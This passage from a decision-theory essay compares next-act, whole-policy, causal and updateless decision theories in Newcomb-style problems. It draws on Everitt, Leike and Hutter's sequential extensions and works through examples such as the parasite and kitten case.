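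Her starting beliefs therefore determine the outcome, but not in Newcomb's problem, where the outcome depends on the difference between the two probabilities. Deliberation always brings that difference below 0.001 if it removes the correlation. To reach 0.474 in the Death case, the probabilities would have to move by unequal steps and at exactly the right speed, or she would have to start at 0.474 with probabilities that sum to exactly 0.9. Khan thinks a reconciliation on these terms looks forced.

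### Evidence from the next act and from the whole policy

An agent that makes several choices in a row can treat its next act as evidence, or its whole plan. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a theory for each. They differ in the probability the agent gives to what it will observe next:

Next act as evidence: P(observation | history, next act)

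Whole policy as evidence: P(observation | history, next act, policy for all later acts)

Causal version: P(observation | history, do(next act))

They illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet it, since petting is a sign of infection. The agent that uses its whole policy as evidence counts this refusal from the start, so it thinks it is probably healthy and skips the doctor. The agent that uses only its next act as evidence can't count the refusal yet, so it sees the doctor. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

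The distinction also matters when the predictor examines the agent once and forecasts what it will finally do. Suppose the agent knows that the box's contents will be the same in every round. Both evidential agents will take both boxes once they have seen the contents. The agent that uses its whole policy already counts this as evidence in the first round, so it concludes that the box is probably empty whatever it does now and takes both boxes from the start. The agent that uses only its next act may take one box in the first round, if it regards that act as a sign of how it will finally choose.

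Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has only one sequential version. Planning to intervene on later acts gives the agent no evidence about the present, so considering only the next act is equivalent to considering all of them. They also examine a Newcomb problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it for two-boxing. The causal agent signs only if the prediction has not yet been made. Neither of the two evidential agents signs, because each expects to take one box anyway.

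Mechanised causal graphs do allow two causal versions, because they have one variable for the act and another for the decision rule that produces it, as Barnett's diagram does. Ordinary causal decision theory sets the act, while an "updateless" version sets the rule, which also changes the prediction. Everitt and colleagues instead define a policy as giving the next act for each possible history. Intervening on such a policy means setting each act it selects, which cuts that act off from whatever the predictor detected.

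The updateless versions also ignore what the agent has observed. This is necessary when the boxes are transparent, because an agent that chose a rule but still took into account that the box was full would have no reason to leave the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000, and one that leaves the $1,000 whenever it sees the million expects $990,010. Updateless causal and evidential decision theory both recommend leaving the $1,000, while the ordinary versions recommend taking it.

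If the predictor examined a learner only once, before the first round, the causal graph needs separate variables for the learning algorithm and the final decision rule. The predictor examined the algorithm, which later produced the rule from experience. Changing the rule does not affect the prediction, so an updateless causal agent that could set only the rule would take both boxes. Changing the algorithm before the examination does affect the prediction. Someone who builds such a learner therefore has a causal reason to make it keep taking one box whatever payouts it receives, even though the learner will never see a round in which taking one box was the better choice.
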